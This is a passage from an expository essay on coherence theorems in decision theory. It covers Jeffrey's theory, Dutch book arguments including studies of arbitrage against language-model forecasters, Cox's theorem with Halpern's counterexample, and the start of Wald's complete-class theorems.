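Savage's P1, P2 and P3 guarantee that an agent respects statewise dominance. In Jeffrey's theory, an agent sometimes shouldn't respect it, because an act can change the probabilities of the states.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of someone who enjoys smoking and is deciding whether to quit. Suppose a long life has desirability 9 and a short one 1, and smoking adds 1 to either. Smoking is better in both states, so it dominates quitting. But if the chance of a long life is 0.5 for a smoker and 0.8 for someone who quits, smoking has a desirability of 6 and quitting 7.4. Jeffrey's formula gives this result without redescribing the states, whereas Savage would describe them differently, for instance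 by how the smoker's body would react to tobacco.

Dominance reasoning is valid if the acts leave the probabilities of the states unchanged. The formula then gives each state the same weight for every act, so an act that is worse than another in every state gets a lower total.

In other cases the act is only evidence about the state. Broome considers a prisoner's dilemma against a twin who thinks very much like you. If you both act nice, you get 5 each. If you both act nasty, you get 1 each. If only one of you acts nasty, the nasty one gets 7 and the other gets nothing. Whatever your twin does, you do better by acting nasty. But if your twin has a 90% chance of doing whatever you do, acting nice has a desirability of 4.5 and acting nasty 1.6. An agent that satisfies all of Bolker's axioms and picks the most desirable act will therefore act nice, even though acting nice is worse in both states.

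Broome thinks this would be a mistake, since your choice doesn't influence your twin. But he defends Jeffrey's theory as an account of value. You would have good reason to be pleased if you learned that you were going to act nice. On this reading, we can't infer from the ranking which trades the agent would accept, so we can't infer a loss from it. Joyce instead uses a version of Bolker's theorem as a common foundation for evidential decision theory, which recommends the most desirable act, and causal decision theory, which ranks acts only by what they would bring about and so recommends acting nasty.

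We might try to define a penalty using only states that the agent considers independent of its acts. But the agent's preferences may not tell us which states those are. Suppose someone might go camping or stay at home, and the weather might be dry or wet. The same transformation, with $c = 0.5$, gives two descriptions of one ranking:

| | First probability | First desirability | Second probability | Second desirability |
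|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camping, dry | 1/4 | 1 | 3/8 | 2/3 |
| Camping, wet | 1/4 | −1 | 1/8 | −2 |
| Home, dry | 1/4 | 0 | 1/4 | 0 |
| Home, wet | 1/4 | 0 | 1/4 | 0 |

In the first description, the chance of dry weather is 1/2 whether or not the person camps. In the second, it is 3/4 given camping and 1/2 given staying home. Both descriptions assign a desirability of 0 to camping and to staying home. A causal decision theorist who thinks the person can't influence the weather would weight the outcomes by the overall chance of dry weather. That chance is 1/2 in the first description, so camping is worth 0 and ties with staying home. In the second it is 5/8, so camping is worth −1/3 and staying home is better. We need to know more about the person's beliefs before we can say whether they have chosen badly.

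Money pumps raise a different difficulty, because a trader can't make some propositions true, such as that it will rain. If an agent has circular preferences among propositions that a trader can make true on request, we can try the pizza eater's pump on it, with the same assumptions about prices and foresight. Violating averaging might also lose an agent money. Suppose it prefers $A$ to $B$, but prefers "A or B" to either. It pays a penny to exchange $A$ for a ticket that yields one or the other, so it ends up a penny poorer with $A$ or $B$, when it could have kept $A$. This assumes that the trader can deliver both, and that the agent doesn't value the suspense. There is no obvious comparable loss from violating impartiality.

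A commenter on the LessWrong post asked how cyclic preferences that someone could money-pump would appear in this framework. Another person replied by citing Broome's work on combining different people's preferences. They knew of no work on that kind of inconsistency outside social choice, but thought there might be some. They also mentioned a paper by Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane on measuring incoherence, and suggested that a version for Jeffrey's framework would be worth having.

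### Where the theorem falls

The theorem meets the broad definition, since it derives probabilities and desirabilities from principles about preference. It fails the penalty definition because it doesn't show that an agent that breaks the axioms loses anything. It fails the narrow definition for the same reason, and also because it assumes completeness, which is disputed.

Thornley includes the Bolker–Jeffrey theorem in his list of theorems that people have called coherence theorems, but it isn't one of Arbital's four. Decision theorists instead apply the word "coherent" to an agent's attitudes, and Broome and Joyce both define it without mentioning a loss. Broome calls preferences coherent if they satisfy the axioms of expected utility theory. Joyce calls belief and preference rankings "EDT-coherent" if they jointly satisfy his axioms for evidential decision theory.

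## Dutch book theorems

Savage and Bolker derived probabilities from preferences over acts or propositions, while Bruno de Finetti started from the prices at which a person would bet. In 1937, he identified your degree of belief in an event with the price at which you would either buy or sell a ticket that pays 1 dollar if the event happens. He called a set of prices *coherent* if no combination of tickets bought or sold at those prices guarantees you a loss. A combination that does is a *Dutch book*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* traces the idea to Ramsey, who mentioned it only in passing.

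### The theorem and its converse

Suppose you have priced finitely many events, and there are finitely many possible cases, each of which determines which events occur. The theorem is that nobody can make a Dutch book against you if and only if some probability distribution over the cases gives every event a probability equal to its price. This is the result used to test the valuations of Gilboa and Samuelson's fund manager, applied here to tickets that pay a dollar or nothing.

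The Dutch book theorem proper is the claim that prices that break the rules of probability allow a sure loss. For additivity, let $A$ and $B$ be events that can't both happen, with prices $a$ and $b$, and let $c$ be your price for "A or B". If $c$ is less than $a + b$, the person on the other side of the bets sells you tickets on $A$ and $B$ and buys from you a ticket on "A or B". If either event happens, you each pay the other a dollar. If neither happens, nobody pays. They keep $a + b - c$ in every case. If $c$ is greater than $a + b$, they reverse all three trades and keep $c - a - b$.

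Violations of the other rules are easier to exploit. If you price an event that is certain to happen below 1, someone can buy the ticket from you and collect the difference. If you price any event above 1, they can sell you the ticket, and if you price it below 0, they can buy it from you. Such bets are enough for the proof if you have priced every event that can be built from the cases. If you have priced only some of them, the proof is geometric. The price lists that fit some probability distribution form a convex set, a flat surface separates that set from any price list outside it, and the coefficients of the surface are the stakes of a Dutch book.

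In 1955, John Kemeny and R. Sherman Lehman independently proved the converse, that you can't suffer a sure loss if your prices are probabilities. The other side's gain, averaged over the cases with those same probabilities, is zero for any stakes, so it can't be positive in every case. The argument for obeying the rules needs the converse too, since there would be little point in obeying them if you could suffer a sure loss anyway.

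### Two examples

*Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* describes someone who assigns a coin a 0.6 chance of heads and a 0.7 chance of tails. Yudkowsky offers them 0.8 apples whether the coin lands heads or tails, in exchange for one apple. By their own probabilities, the gamble is worth (0.6 × 0.8) + (0.7 × 0.8) = 1.04 apples, so they accept and are certain to lose 0.2 apples. They would also pay $1.30 for two tickets, one that pays $1 on heads and one that pays $1 on tails, though together the tickets always return exactly $1.

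Weights that add up to less than 1 also hurt the agent, because they lead it to turn down sure gains. If they total 0.9, the agent values a guaranteed 1.1 apples at 0.99 apples and refuses to trade one apple for them.

The second example concerns conditional probability. A ticket on "R given Q" pays a dollar if both events happen, pays nothing if only Q happens, and refunds its price if Q doesn't happen. Suppose you price Q at 0.6, "R given Q" at 0.7, and "Q and R" at 0.2. Given the first two prices, the third should be 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42. The other side therefore sells you ten tickets on Q and ten on "R given Q", and buys ten tickets on "Q and R" from you.

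| | Q fails | Q happens, R fails | Both happen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten tickets on Q, sold at 0.6 | +6 | −4 | −4 |
| Ten tickets on R given Q, sold at 0.7 | 0 | +7 | −3 |
| Ten tickets on Q and R, bought at 0.2 | −2 | −2 | +8 |
| Other side's gain | +4 | +1 | +1 |

Yudkowsky leaves the general proof to the reader. If the other side sells seven tickets on Q instead of ten, it gains 2.20 dollars in all three cases, which is ten times the difference between 0.42 and 0.20. More generally, let $x$, $y$ and $z$ be the prices of tickets on Q, "R given Q" and "Q and R". If the other side sells $y$ tickets on Q and one on "R given Q", and buys one on "Q and R", its gain is always $xy - z$. If that is negative, reversing the trades makes the gain positive.

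### What the prices assume

De Finetti's agent buys and sells a bet at the same price. Real bookmakers set different prices for buying and selling, and Yudkowsky gives one good reason for this. Someone who chooses which side of a bet to take may know something the bookmaker doesn't, so their wish to buy is evidence that the price is too low.

The agent must also value money linearly over the range of the stakes, so that winning a dollar is exactly as good as losing one is bad. Otherwise, the agent might accept each bet alone but refuse them together. For example, someone who has $100 and needs $50 for the fare home could reasonably stake $50 on heads or $50 on rain, but not both. Small stakes reduce this problem because gaining or losing a few cents rarely changes how much the next few cents are worth to the agent.

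Finally, the prices must express your beliefs. *The Mathematics of Dutch Book Arguments* (2013) treats the theorem and its converse as only one of three premises in the argument for probabilistic beliefs. Christensen (2001), in *Preference-Based Arguments for Probabilism*, points out that Dutch book arguments, like arguments from representation theorems, have to connect beliefs with preferences. It isn't clear that preferences have anything to do with whether a belief is reasonable.

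Mathematical statements are an awkward case for Dutch book arguments. Suppose you have no idea whether some complicated arithmetical statement is true and price it at 0.5. The statement is either necessarily true or necessarily false, so anyone who knows which can guarantee a profit. Yet 0.5 may reflect your evidence better than 0 or 1 would. The difficulty also applies to computers, since checking a large set of prices for complete coherence is in general computationally intractable.

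The philosopher Alan Hájek raised a different objection, that the same incoherent prices also make a sure *gain* possible. If someone buys both coin tickets from you at 0.6 and 0.7, you collect 1.30 dollars and pay out 1, so you might set incoherent prices in the hope of meeting such a buyer. Hájek himself answers that agents should accept favorable bets as well as fair ones. Someone who prices heads and tails at 0.5 each would also sell at 0.6 and 0.7, so a coherent agent can make the same gain.

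The theorem concerns the loss an incoherent agent would suffer if it made and settled the bets. The agent may never meet a bookie clever enough to offer them, or may refuse to bet.

### Changing beliefs over time

David Lewis used a Dutch book to defend *conditionalization*, the rule that when you learn E, your new probability for S should be your old probability for S given E. Suppose you give a medical test a 0.2 chance of coming back positive, and give the patient a 0.5 chance of being infected if it does. But you plan to raise the chance of infection to 0.6 if the test is positive. A bookie sells you, for 2 cents, a ticket that pays 10 cents if the test is positive. He also pays you 50 cents for a ticket that pays a dollar if the patient is infected, and agrees to cancel this sale if the test is negative.

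If the test is negative, you lose 2 cents. If it is positive, you have gained 8 cents, but the bookie now sells you an infection ticket for 60 cents. The two infection tickets cancel out at a loss of 10 cents, so you again lose 2 cents overall. The worked example in Talbott (2008), in *Supplement to Bayesian Epistemology*, uses the same amounts, and its third bet must also come after the other two.

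This argument is weaker than de Finetti's. The bookie has to know beforehand that you will go up to 0.6, because if you were going to drop to 0.4 instead, he would need the opposite bets. So the argument works only against an agent that *plans* to update in some other way, and doesn't cover one that changes its mind unpredictably. An agent that knows its own plan could also foresee the loss and refuse the first two tickets, much as the pizza eater could refuse the onion slice.

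The theorems behind these arguments also need non-trivial assumptions about what you might learn, according to the abstract of Dmitri Gallow's *Diachronic Dutch Books and Evidential Import* (2019, listed on PhilArchive). In the example, we assumed that you would learn whether the test was positive or negative, and nothing else relevant.

Kemeny and Lehman's converse covers a finite number of bets at a single set of prices, so it doesn't rule out the kind of loss in the example, even though the prices there are coherent at each moment. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes this as a difficulty for anyone who wants Dutch books to justify several norms at once, because even agents that obey the basic rules of probability are then open to some Dutch books.

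### Inaccuracy instead of lost money

In 1998 Joyce argued, without appealing to bets, that if your beliefs break the rules of probability, some coherent alternative is more accurate whatever happens. Joel Predd and colleagues proved a general theorem of this kind in 2009. *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (Dragonevskiy 2026) restates it for the *Brier score*, which is the average squared difference between forecast and outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't.

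Take the forecasts of 0.6 for heads and 0.7 for tails again. The nearest coherent pair is 0.45 and 0.55.

| Total squared error | Coin lands heads | Coin lands tails |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasts 0.6 and 0.7 | 0.16 + 0.49 = 0.65 | 0.36 + 0.09 = 0.45 |
| Forecasts 0.45 and 0.55 | 0.605 | 0.405 |

The coherent pair is better by 0.045 either way, which is the squared distance between the two pairs. In general, let $q$ be an incoherent list of forecasts, $q^*$ the nearest coherent list and $w$ the list of outcomes. Then in every possible case

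$$\lVert q^* - w \rVert^2 \;\le\; \lVert q - w \rVert^2 - \lVert q - q^* \rVert^2.$$

Conversely, no rival has a lower squared error than a coherent forecaster in every case, because the coherent forecaster's forecasts have the lowest expected squared error under its own probabilities.

This version needs no assumptions about money or trading, but its result depends on how we measure inaccuracy. If we add up absolute errors instead of squared ones, credences of 0.6 in heads and 0.7 in tails score 1.1 when the coin lands heads and 0.9 when it lands tails. These scores sum to 2, as do any coherent pair's, so no coherent pair can be more accurate in both cases.

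### Separate prices for buying and selling

Gilboa and Samuelson's fund manager thinks the chance of some event is between 0.4 and 0.6. Suppose she will buy a ticket that pays $1 if the event happens for up to $0.40, sell one for $0.60 or more, and not trade at prices in between. She treats a ticket on the opposite event the same way. Anyone who buys both tickets from her pays at least $1.20 for a certain $1, and anyone who sells her both gets at most $0.80 and owes her $1. Nobody can guarantee a profit from these trades, even though she has no single probability for the event.

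In 1991 Peter Walley developed the theory of such prices, which he called lower and upper *previsions*. A set of buying and selling prices avoids sure loss if and only if at least one probability distribution gives every bet an expected value between its two prices. Walley calls the prices coherent only if each one also reflects what the others commit the agent to. If the manager raised only her selling price for the opposite event to 0.7, she would still avoid sure loss, but her prices would no longer be coherent. She is already willing to buy the first ticket for 0.4, which gives her the same wins and losses as selling the opposite one for 0.6.

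Coherence in this technical sense doesn't require completeness. Suppose a manager is offered a ticket at 0.50 and has no preference between buying it and leaving it. If the seller drops the price to 0.49, she still has no preference between buying and leaving, even though she would rather pay 0.49 than 0.50. This pattern is called a preferential gap. De Finetti's version rules out such gaps because he assumed one price for each event before defining coherence.

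Her prices could still leave her open to a penalty under Arbital's description of Dutch book arguments, which also counts rejecting a certain gain. If someone offers her the two tickets for 0.45 each and she considers them separately, she turns down both and misses a sure profit of 0.10. She can avoid this by considering the offers together, since the two tickets cost 0.90 and are certain to pay a dollar.

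### Arbitrage against language models

De Finetti's test doesn't require knowing the outcome, so researchers can use it on forecasts about events years away. In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024), Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues asked models logically related questions in separate queries and treated the answers as prices. They checked the answers against ten rules, including the one for conditional probability that Yudkowsky's second example breaks. For each rule, they gave most forecasters 200 sets of questions based on prediction markets and 300 based on news articles.

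Their measure is the profit a trader could guarantee against an automated market maker that starts at the model's probabilities and moves its prices as the trader buys. If a model gives an event probability $p$ and its negation $q$, the profit is

$$-2\log\!\left(\sqrt{p(1-q)} + \sqrt{(1-p)q}\right).$$

They counted 0.01 or more as a violation, which is roughly what 0.5 and 0.6 produce. The coin prices of 0.6 and 0.7 produce about 0.095. OpenAI's o1-mini, then among the best reasoning models, violated the negation rule on 58% of the market questions and 52% of the news questions.

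*Dutch Books for Language Models* (Andrews and Sarkar 2026) tests 15 models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Each model saw a stock's last 60 daily returns and estimated the chance that the next day's return would fall in each of four ranges and in each combination of two or three of them. Each of these 14 questions went to a fresh session. A linear program then found the largest profit a trader could guarantee per dollar staked. If every forecast can be changed by up to a fixed amount, this profit equals the smallest such amount that allows the whole set to be made coherent, which is 0.15 in the coin example.

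Averaged over 100 combinations of stock and date, this profit ranged from 0.002 for GPT-OSS-120B to 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2. The models' Brier scores differed far less, from 0.197 to 0.216. Randomness explains little of GPT-OSS-120B's incoherence, since 95% of its answers were identical in all five runs. But the profit for this model fell almost to zero when a single query covered all 14 events, and rose when the person asking mentioned a gut feeling of "around 70%".

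The effect of asking everything at once raises the question of whether prices given in separate sessions belong to one agent. The theorem applies to one agent's prices, but a model answering in 14 separate sessions has no access in any one session to its answers in the others. *Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) recommends giving the model a fixed role within each batch of questions, because it isn't clear that answers given in different roles should agree. A trader who could bet against every session could still exploit inconsistencies between them, even if the answers came from different roles.

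The most recent models can be quite coherent even across sessions. *Latent Coherence* (Potash, 2026) asked seven models to read short records, such as an inspection log for a faulty machine, and estimate the probability of some event. In other sessions, the models estimated the probability of each hidden cause and of the event given each cause. The direct estimate should equal the average of the conditional estimates, weighted by the probability of each cause. It was off by an average of 1.5 percentage points for GPT-6.1 Sol and 1.9 for Claude Opus 5.5. Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM 5.3 had larger gaps, equal in average size. When Potash reworded the questions, GLM's gaps mostly scattered around zero, while Gemini's persisted, so averaging several answers would help GLM more.

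Coherent forecasts tend to be more accurate. Andrews and Sarkar found a rank correlation of 0.91 between coherence and accuracy across models, and in Potash's data larger gaps were associated with larger errors within every model. But the relationship depends on the test. For the negation rule, Paleka and colleagues found a correlation of 0.60 between violations and Brier scores on market questions and −0.36 on news questions. A model that answered 50% to everything would pass that rule. When Dragonevskiy trained small models to resist Dutch books, half the runs ended up producing uninformative answers until he added a term that rewarded calibration.

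Making incoherent forecasts coherent has mixed effects on accuracy, for a related reason. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (Yuan, Alur et al., 2026) tests several ways of reconciling a GPT-5.1-based forecaster's answers to each original question and to generated questions logically related to it. Projecting the forecasts onto a consistent set improved the Brier score on the original questions by 2.8%. An untrained language model also made the forecasts fully consistent but worsened the score by 4.0%. A model trained to read the forecaster's reasoning improved the score by 9.3% and removed 82–90% of the inconsistency, depending on the measure.

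Predd's theorem guarantees only that total accuracy improves over all the related questions, so a single forecast can still get worse. When we moved the coin forecasts to 0.45 and 0.55, the forecast for heads became less accurate for the case where the coin lands heads.

### Beliefs without preferences

De Finetti's theorem meets the penalty definition because prices that aren't probabilities expose the agent to a sure loss. The accuracy theorems, with inaccuracy as the penalty, and Walley's result about avoiding sure loss meet it too. All of these results also meet the broad definition. Andrews calls de Finetti's result both a coherence theorem and a representation theorem, and both names fit because its equivalence connects a penalty with a mathematical structure.

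No Dutch book theorem meets the narrow definition. Someone with circular preferences among pizza toppings could still have coherent prices for every horse in a race. Showing that those preferences can cost them money requires a different argument, the money pump. Coherent beliefs also don't guarantee that an agent maximizes expected utility. It could know the odds of every gamble and still always choose the one with the least bad worst outcome.

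De Finetti's prices express preferences between tickets and money. But the theorem assumes that the agent already has these preferences, and that it values a package of tickets at the sum of their individual prices.

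## Cox's theorem

Dutch book arguments justify the rules of probability by showing what an agent could lose by breaking them. The physicist Richard Cox wanted to derive the same rules from common sense about evidence, without mentioning bets or long-run frequencies. He published his derivation in *Probability, Frequency, and Reasonable Expectation* (1946) and restated it in a book, *The Algebra of Probable Inference* (1961).

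### Cox's assumptions

Cox uses a real number to measure how plausible some evidence makes a statement. The number need not lie between 0 and 1. If $(A \mid E)$ is the plausibility of $A$ on evidence $E$, his two main assumptions are that there are functions $S$ and $F$ for which

$$(\text{not-}A \mid E) = S\big[(A \mid E)\big],$$

$$(A \text{ and } B \mid E) = F\big[(A \mid E),\ (B \mid A \text{ and } E)\big].$$

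Cox assumes that the plausibility of a statement determines that of its negation. He also assumes that the plausibility of "$A$ and $B$" depends only on how plausible $A$ is and how plausible $B$ would be if we added $A$ to the evidence. Finally, he assumes that the functions describing these two relationships are smooth enough to differentiate twice.

He illustrates the second assumption with Sir John Maundeville, who wrote that on a clear day one could still see Noah's Ark on Mount Ararat. To believe this on his word, we have to accept three things, each of which adds some doubt: that he was writing from memory and not making it up, that his memory was sound, and that he or his informants had really seen the Ark.

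Using a single number to represent a belief is already a substantial assumption. In *Cox's Theorem Revisited*, the computer scientist Joseph Halpern points out that any two numbers can be compared, so no two beliefs can be incomparable. This is much like assuming completeness for preferences. The assumption excludes Gilboa and Samuelson's fund manager, who has only a range of probabilities for an event.

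### Why "and" becomes multiplication

Let $x$, $y$ and $z$ be the plausibilities of the three steps in Maundeville's story, each on the assumption that the earlier steps hold. We can combine the first two steps and then add the third, or combine the last two and then put the first in front. Both calculations give the plausibility of the same statement, so they must agree:

$$F\big(F(x,y),\,z\big) = F\big(x,\,F(y,z)\big).$$

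Multiplication satisfies this *associativity equation*, but so do other rules. Someone who reports percentages would use $xy/100$. An agent that tracks odds, which is Arbital's example, would use $xy/(1+x+y)$. If the odds are 3 to 1 for $A$, and even for $B$ given $A$, this rule gives odds of 3 to 5 for $A$ and $B$ together. In probabilities, that is 3/4 × 1/2 = 3/8.

These rules are just multiplication on different scales, and Cox showed that the same is true of every solution that is smooth enough. With certainty set at 1, there is always a function $P$ such that

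$$P\big(F(x,y)\big) = P(x)\,P(y).$$

For odds, $P(x)$ is $x/(1+x)$. Replacing every plausibility $x$ with $P(x)$ lets us use the ordinary product rule. *Lectures on Probability, Entropy, and Statistical Physics* (2008) calls the converted numbers "regraduated" plausibilities.

Taking the smaller of two numbers is also associative, but no change of scale turns it into multiplication. The smaller of $x$ and $x$ is always $x$, while multiplying a number by itself leaves it unchanged only if the number is 0 or 1. In 1990, Didier Dubois and Henri Prade described an agent that uses this rule. It treats a chain of claims as exactly as plausible as the least plausible claim in it, so it may find ten lucky throws of a die as plausible as one. Cox's smoothness assumption excludes the rule because the rule's graph has a crease where the two numbers are equal. Cox's remark that a long run of luck is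 less probable than a short one is a better reason to exclude it.

### Why "not" becomes subtraction

Once "and" means multiplication, a similar argument restricts $S$. Consider the statement that it will rain but not pour. Let $z$ be the plausibility of rain and $y$ the plausibility that it won't pour. We can start with rain and multiply by the plausibility that it won't pour if it rains, or start with its not pouring and multiply by the plausibility that it will rain anyway. For these to agree, we need

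$$z\,S\!\left(\frac{S(y)}{z}\right) = y\,S\!\left(\frac{S(z)}{y}\right).$$

Cox proved that $S$ must then satisfy

$$x^r + S(x)^r = 1$$

for some constant $r$. If $r$ is 1, the plausibilities of a statement and its negation add up to 1, as probabilities do. Cox chose this value only because it was convenient. With any other value, raising every plausibility to the power $r$ gives probabilities. *Uncertainty quantification in mechanics* (2026) therefore describes the rules of probability as unique "up to a constant exponent".

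### The order of evidence

In *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, Yudkowsky instead describes the theorem as starting from the requirement that seeing A and then B should leave you in the same state of belief as seeing B and then A, "plus some other assumptions".

Cox's notation already includes this requirement, because the plausibility of a statement depends on the evidence, and "A and B" is the same evidence as "B and A". Cox's example is from a nursery rhyme, "Tuesday we iron and Wednesday we mend", which means the same if we mention Wednesday first. *From Hume to Jaynes* (2025) shows that Bayes's rule also follows from the order not mattering. We can calculate the plausibility of "A and B" starting from either statement, and setting the two products equal gives the rule. But this derivation assumes the product rule, which Cox needed the associativity equation to derive.

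Order-independence by itself is a weak requirement. An agent that never changes its mind meets it, and so does the weakest-link agent. The theorem's conclusion therefore depends mostly on the other assumptions, which Yudkowsky's summary omits.

### Halpern's counterexample

In 1988 the AI researcher Peter Cheeseman called Cox's theorem the "strongest argument for use of standard (Bayesian) probability theory". *A Counterexample to Theorems of Cox and Fine* (Halpern, 1999) constructs an agent whose plausibilities can't be rescaled to obey the product rule, even though the agent has the required functions $S$ and $F$ and both are infinitely differentiable.

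The agent considers twelve possible worlds in four groups of three. Suppose it has learned which group the actual world is in. The table gives its plausibilities, where $\delta$ is a tiny positive number.

| Relative weights of the three worlds | First or second world, given the group | First world, given that it is the first or second | First world, given the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 2, 6 | 5/11 | 3/5 | 3/11 |
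| 5, 6, 8 | 11/19 | 5/11 | 5/19 |
| 3, 8, 8 | 11/19 | 3/11 | 3/19 |
| 3, 2, 14 | 5/19 | 3/5 | $(3-\delta)/19$ |

In each row, applying $F$ to the second and third columns must give the fourth. We can combine 11/19, 5/11 and 3/5 in two ways. If we start with the first two, the second row gives 5/19, and the last row then gives $(3-\delta)/19$. If we start with the last two, the first row gives 3/11, and the third row then gives 3/19. So $F$ isn't associative.

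Cox's argument does not exclude this agent, because it requires associativity only for plausibilities that occur as three successive steps in one chain of reasoning. With twelve worlds, the plausibilities 11/19, 5/11 and 3/5 never occur together in this way.

The agent is very close to an ordinary Bayesian. On any fixed evidence, its plausibilities are probabilities, and they don't depend on the order in which the evidence arrived. Its only fault is that its plausibilities on different evidence are slightly inconsistent with each other. If it used them as prices for conditional bets, a trader could use Yudkowsky's scheme to gain $\delta/19$ dollars for certain. Halpern conjectured that every agent satisfying Cox's assumptions is close to a Bayesian in some sense, but he left open how to define "close". He thought probability had many other justifications and was not arguing against it.

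Halpern wrote that Cox overlooked the need for $F$ to be associative everywhere, but later corrected this after Paul Snow pointed out that Cox had explicitly assumed it in 1946. Halpern thought the assumption made the theorem less compelling. Associativity and smoothness already imply that $F$ is multiplication on some scale, even if $F$ has nothing to do with belief. Cox's proof also requires the equation for $S$ to hold everywhere, including for numbers that are not the plausibility of anything.

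### Repairing the theorem

Jeff Paris gave a rigorous proof in 1994 by adding a *density* condition. Roughly, for any three numbers between 0 and 1, some argument must have three successive steps with plausibilities as close to those numbers as we like. Because $F$ is continuous, it must then be associative everywhere. But the condition requires infinitely many possibilities. Terenin and Draper (2015), in *Cox's Theorem and the Jaynesian Interpretation of Probability*, object that Paris's version and Kevin Van Horn's similar one from 2003 don't even apply to a pair of dice.

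One can get around this by adding an unlimited supply of fair coin tosses to the problem, which is also a way to meet Savage's P6. Halpern objects that the agent must then have beliefs about events nobody was interested in. He also considers an agent that uses the same $F$ and $S$ for many finite problems, which together supply enough combinations. He finds this more reasonable, but it still excludes an agent that recognizes only finitely many degrees of belief.

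Terenin and Draper instead require that the theory still work if we imagine repeating a problem independently. This excludes Halpern's agent. With three repetitions, one for each of the plausibilities 11/19, 5/11 and 3/5, an argument about all three repetitions has those numbers as its successive steps, so $F$ has to combine them associatively. This requirement seems natural for a theory of uncertainty and covers the dice, but it still assumes that plausibilities are real numbers.

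Van Horn (2017), in *From Propositional Logic to Plausible Reasoning*, drops that assumption, and doesn't assume $F$ or $S$ either. He imposes four requirements:

- Logically equivalent statements are interchangeable.
- Defining a new symbol does not change the plausibility of statements that don't mention it.
- Adding irrelevant information changes nothing.
- If $A$ implies $B$ on the evidence but $B$ does not imply $A$, then $A$ is less plausible than $B$.

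Van Horn proves that plausibilities must then correspond to particular probabilities. The probability of $A$ is the number of combinations of true and false that fit the evidence and make $A$ true, divided by the total number that fit the evidence. If all we know is "A or B", three combinations fit, and $A$ is true in two of them, so its probability is 2/3.

This conclusion is stronger than Cox's. It implies that even after 99 ravens have turned out to be black, the probability that the next one is black is still 1/2 if the evidence doesn't connect one raven's color with another's. The philosopher Rudolf Carnap had explicitly rejected this way of assigning probabilities. Van Horn answers that any connection between the ravens belongs in the evidence. He leaves open whether we can always express such background knowledge as propositions.

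### Squared probabilities

Even a repaired theorem doesn't protect an agent against sure losses. Suppose an agent's plausibilities are the squares of probabilities. If exactly one of two events will happen, and their probabilities are 0.6 and 0.4, the agent reports 0.36 and 0.16.

These numbers satisfy Cox's assumptions. The square of a product is the product of the squares, so $F$ is multiplication. For negation, $S(x) = (1-\sqrt{x})^2$, which converts 0.36, the square of 0.6, into 0.16, the square of 0.4. This is the case where $r$ is 1/2. Cox lists the square of a probability among the possible scales. He compares the choice of scale to measuring the steepness of a staircase by either its angle or its ratio of rise to width.

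Suppose the agent sells a ticket on each event at these prices, and each ticket pays 1 dollar if its event happens. The agent takes in 0.36 + 0.16 = 0.52 dollars and has to pay out 1 dollar whichever event occurs, so it is certain to lose 0.48 dollars.

The agent could avoid this loss by taking the square roots of its plausibilities before it sets its prices. Cox's theorem doesn't require that step, because under the theorem 0.36 and 0.6 are equally good ways to express the same degree of belief. The choice between them matters when they are used as prices for a ticket that pays a dollar, which is why de Finetti had to link belief to betting before he could derive a loss.

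Conversely, the fund manager can avoid sure loss even though she doesn't satisfy Cox's assumptions.

### Probability without agents

Cox's theorem meets only the broad definition of a coherence theorem, because it attaches no penalty to violating its assumptions. The broad usage also occurs outside the debate about AI. *Relative plausibility versus probabilism* (2026), a paper on legal proof, calls Cox's assumptions "basic coherence requirements" without mentioning any loss from violating them.

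Yudkowsky calls Cox's theorem "professional-grade" to contrast it with the informal demonstrations in his essay. The theorem has a difficult proof and concerns why an agent should reason with probabilities rather than something completely different, which is a question the essay sets out to answer.

Wentworth values the theorem for a different reason. He considers it the most fundamental foundation for probability he knows, because it explains why the same laws appear in theories that start from frequencies, bets or data compression. For example, if it rained on 40 of the last 100 days, and 10 of those 40 were also windy, the share of days with both rain and wind is 40/100 × 10/40 = 10/100. These frequencies combine as Cox requires, although they aren't anyone's beliefs.

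For the same reason, Wentworth says that foundations like Cox's imply nothing about agents or utilities. A program that forecasts the weather could satisfy all of Cox's assumptions without wanting anything or making a choice.

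## Complete-class theorems

Cox's theorem is about belief, whereas the statistician Abraham Wald studied how to act on evidence. In the 1940s he showed that, under certain conditions, for any rule that turns observations into actions, there is a rule a Bayesian could choose that does at least as well in every possible state of the world. In *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, Yudkowsky calls Wald's theorem the real argument for expected utility, but admits he doesn't know how to demonstrate it simply. With only two possible states of the world, the main idea can be shown on a small graph.

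### Decision rules and their risks

Suppose an inspector must ship or scrap a machine part, which may be sound or cracked, and can test it first. In Wald's terms, "sound" and "cracked" are the *states*, the test results are the *observations*, and shipping and scrapping are the *actions*. A *loss* is a number that measures how bad each action is in each state. Let the loss be 10 for shipping a cracked part, 2 for scrapping a sound one, and 0 otherwise. A *decision rule* assigns an action to each observation.

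The inspector knows that the test flags 80% of cracked parts and 10% of sound ones, but may have no idea how common cracks are. She can still calculate each rule's average loss in each state, which statisticians call its *risk*. If $F(x \mid \theta)$ is the probability of observation $x$ in state $\theta$, and $L$ is the loss, the risk of rule $\delta$ is

$$R(\theta,\delta) = \sum_x F(x \mid \theta)\,L\big(\theta,\delta(x)\big).$$

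| Rule | Risk if sound | Risk if cracked |
|---|---|---|
| Always ship | 0 | 10 |
| Always scrap | 2 | 0 |
| Scrap only flagged parts | 0.2 | 2 |
| Scrap only unflagged parts | 1.8 | 8 |

Scrapping only flagged parts is better in both states than scrapping only unflagged ones. None of the first three rules is better than another in both states, so choosing among them seems to require an opinion about how common cracks are. Rougier (2017) explains in *Statistical Decision Theory* that frequentist statisticians, who are averse to such opinions, narrow the choice by discarding obviously bad rules.

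A Bayesian starts with a *prior*, a probability for each state before any observation. A *Bayes rule* for a prior is a decision rule with the lowest average risk under that prior. Scrapping only flagged parts is a Bayes rule if the prior probability of a crack is between about 0.024 and 0.474. Below that range, shipping everything is better, and above it, scrapping everything is better.

Rougier also proves that a Bayesian can find the best rule by choosing the best action for each observation separately. Suppose one part in ten is cracked. By Bayes's theorem, a flagged part is then cracked with probability 0.08/(0.08 + 0.09), or about 0.47. Shipping it has an expected loss of 4.7 and scrapping it about 1.1, so the inspector should scrap it. An unflagged part is cracked with probability 0.024, so she should ship it. Yudkowsky can therefore describe Wald's theorem as being about Bayesian updating,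 although the theorem starts with a comparison of whole rules.

### The finite theorem

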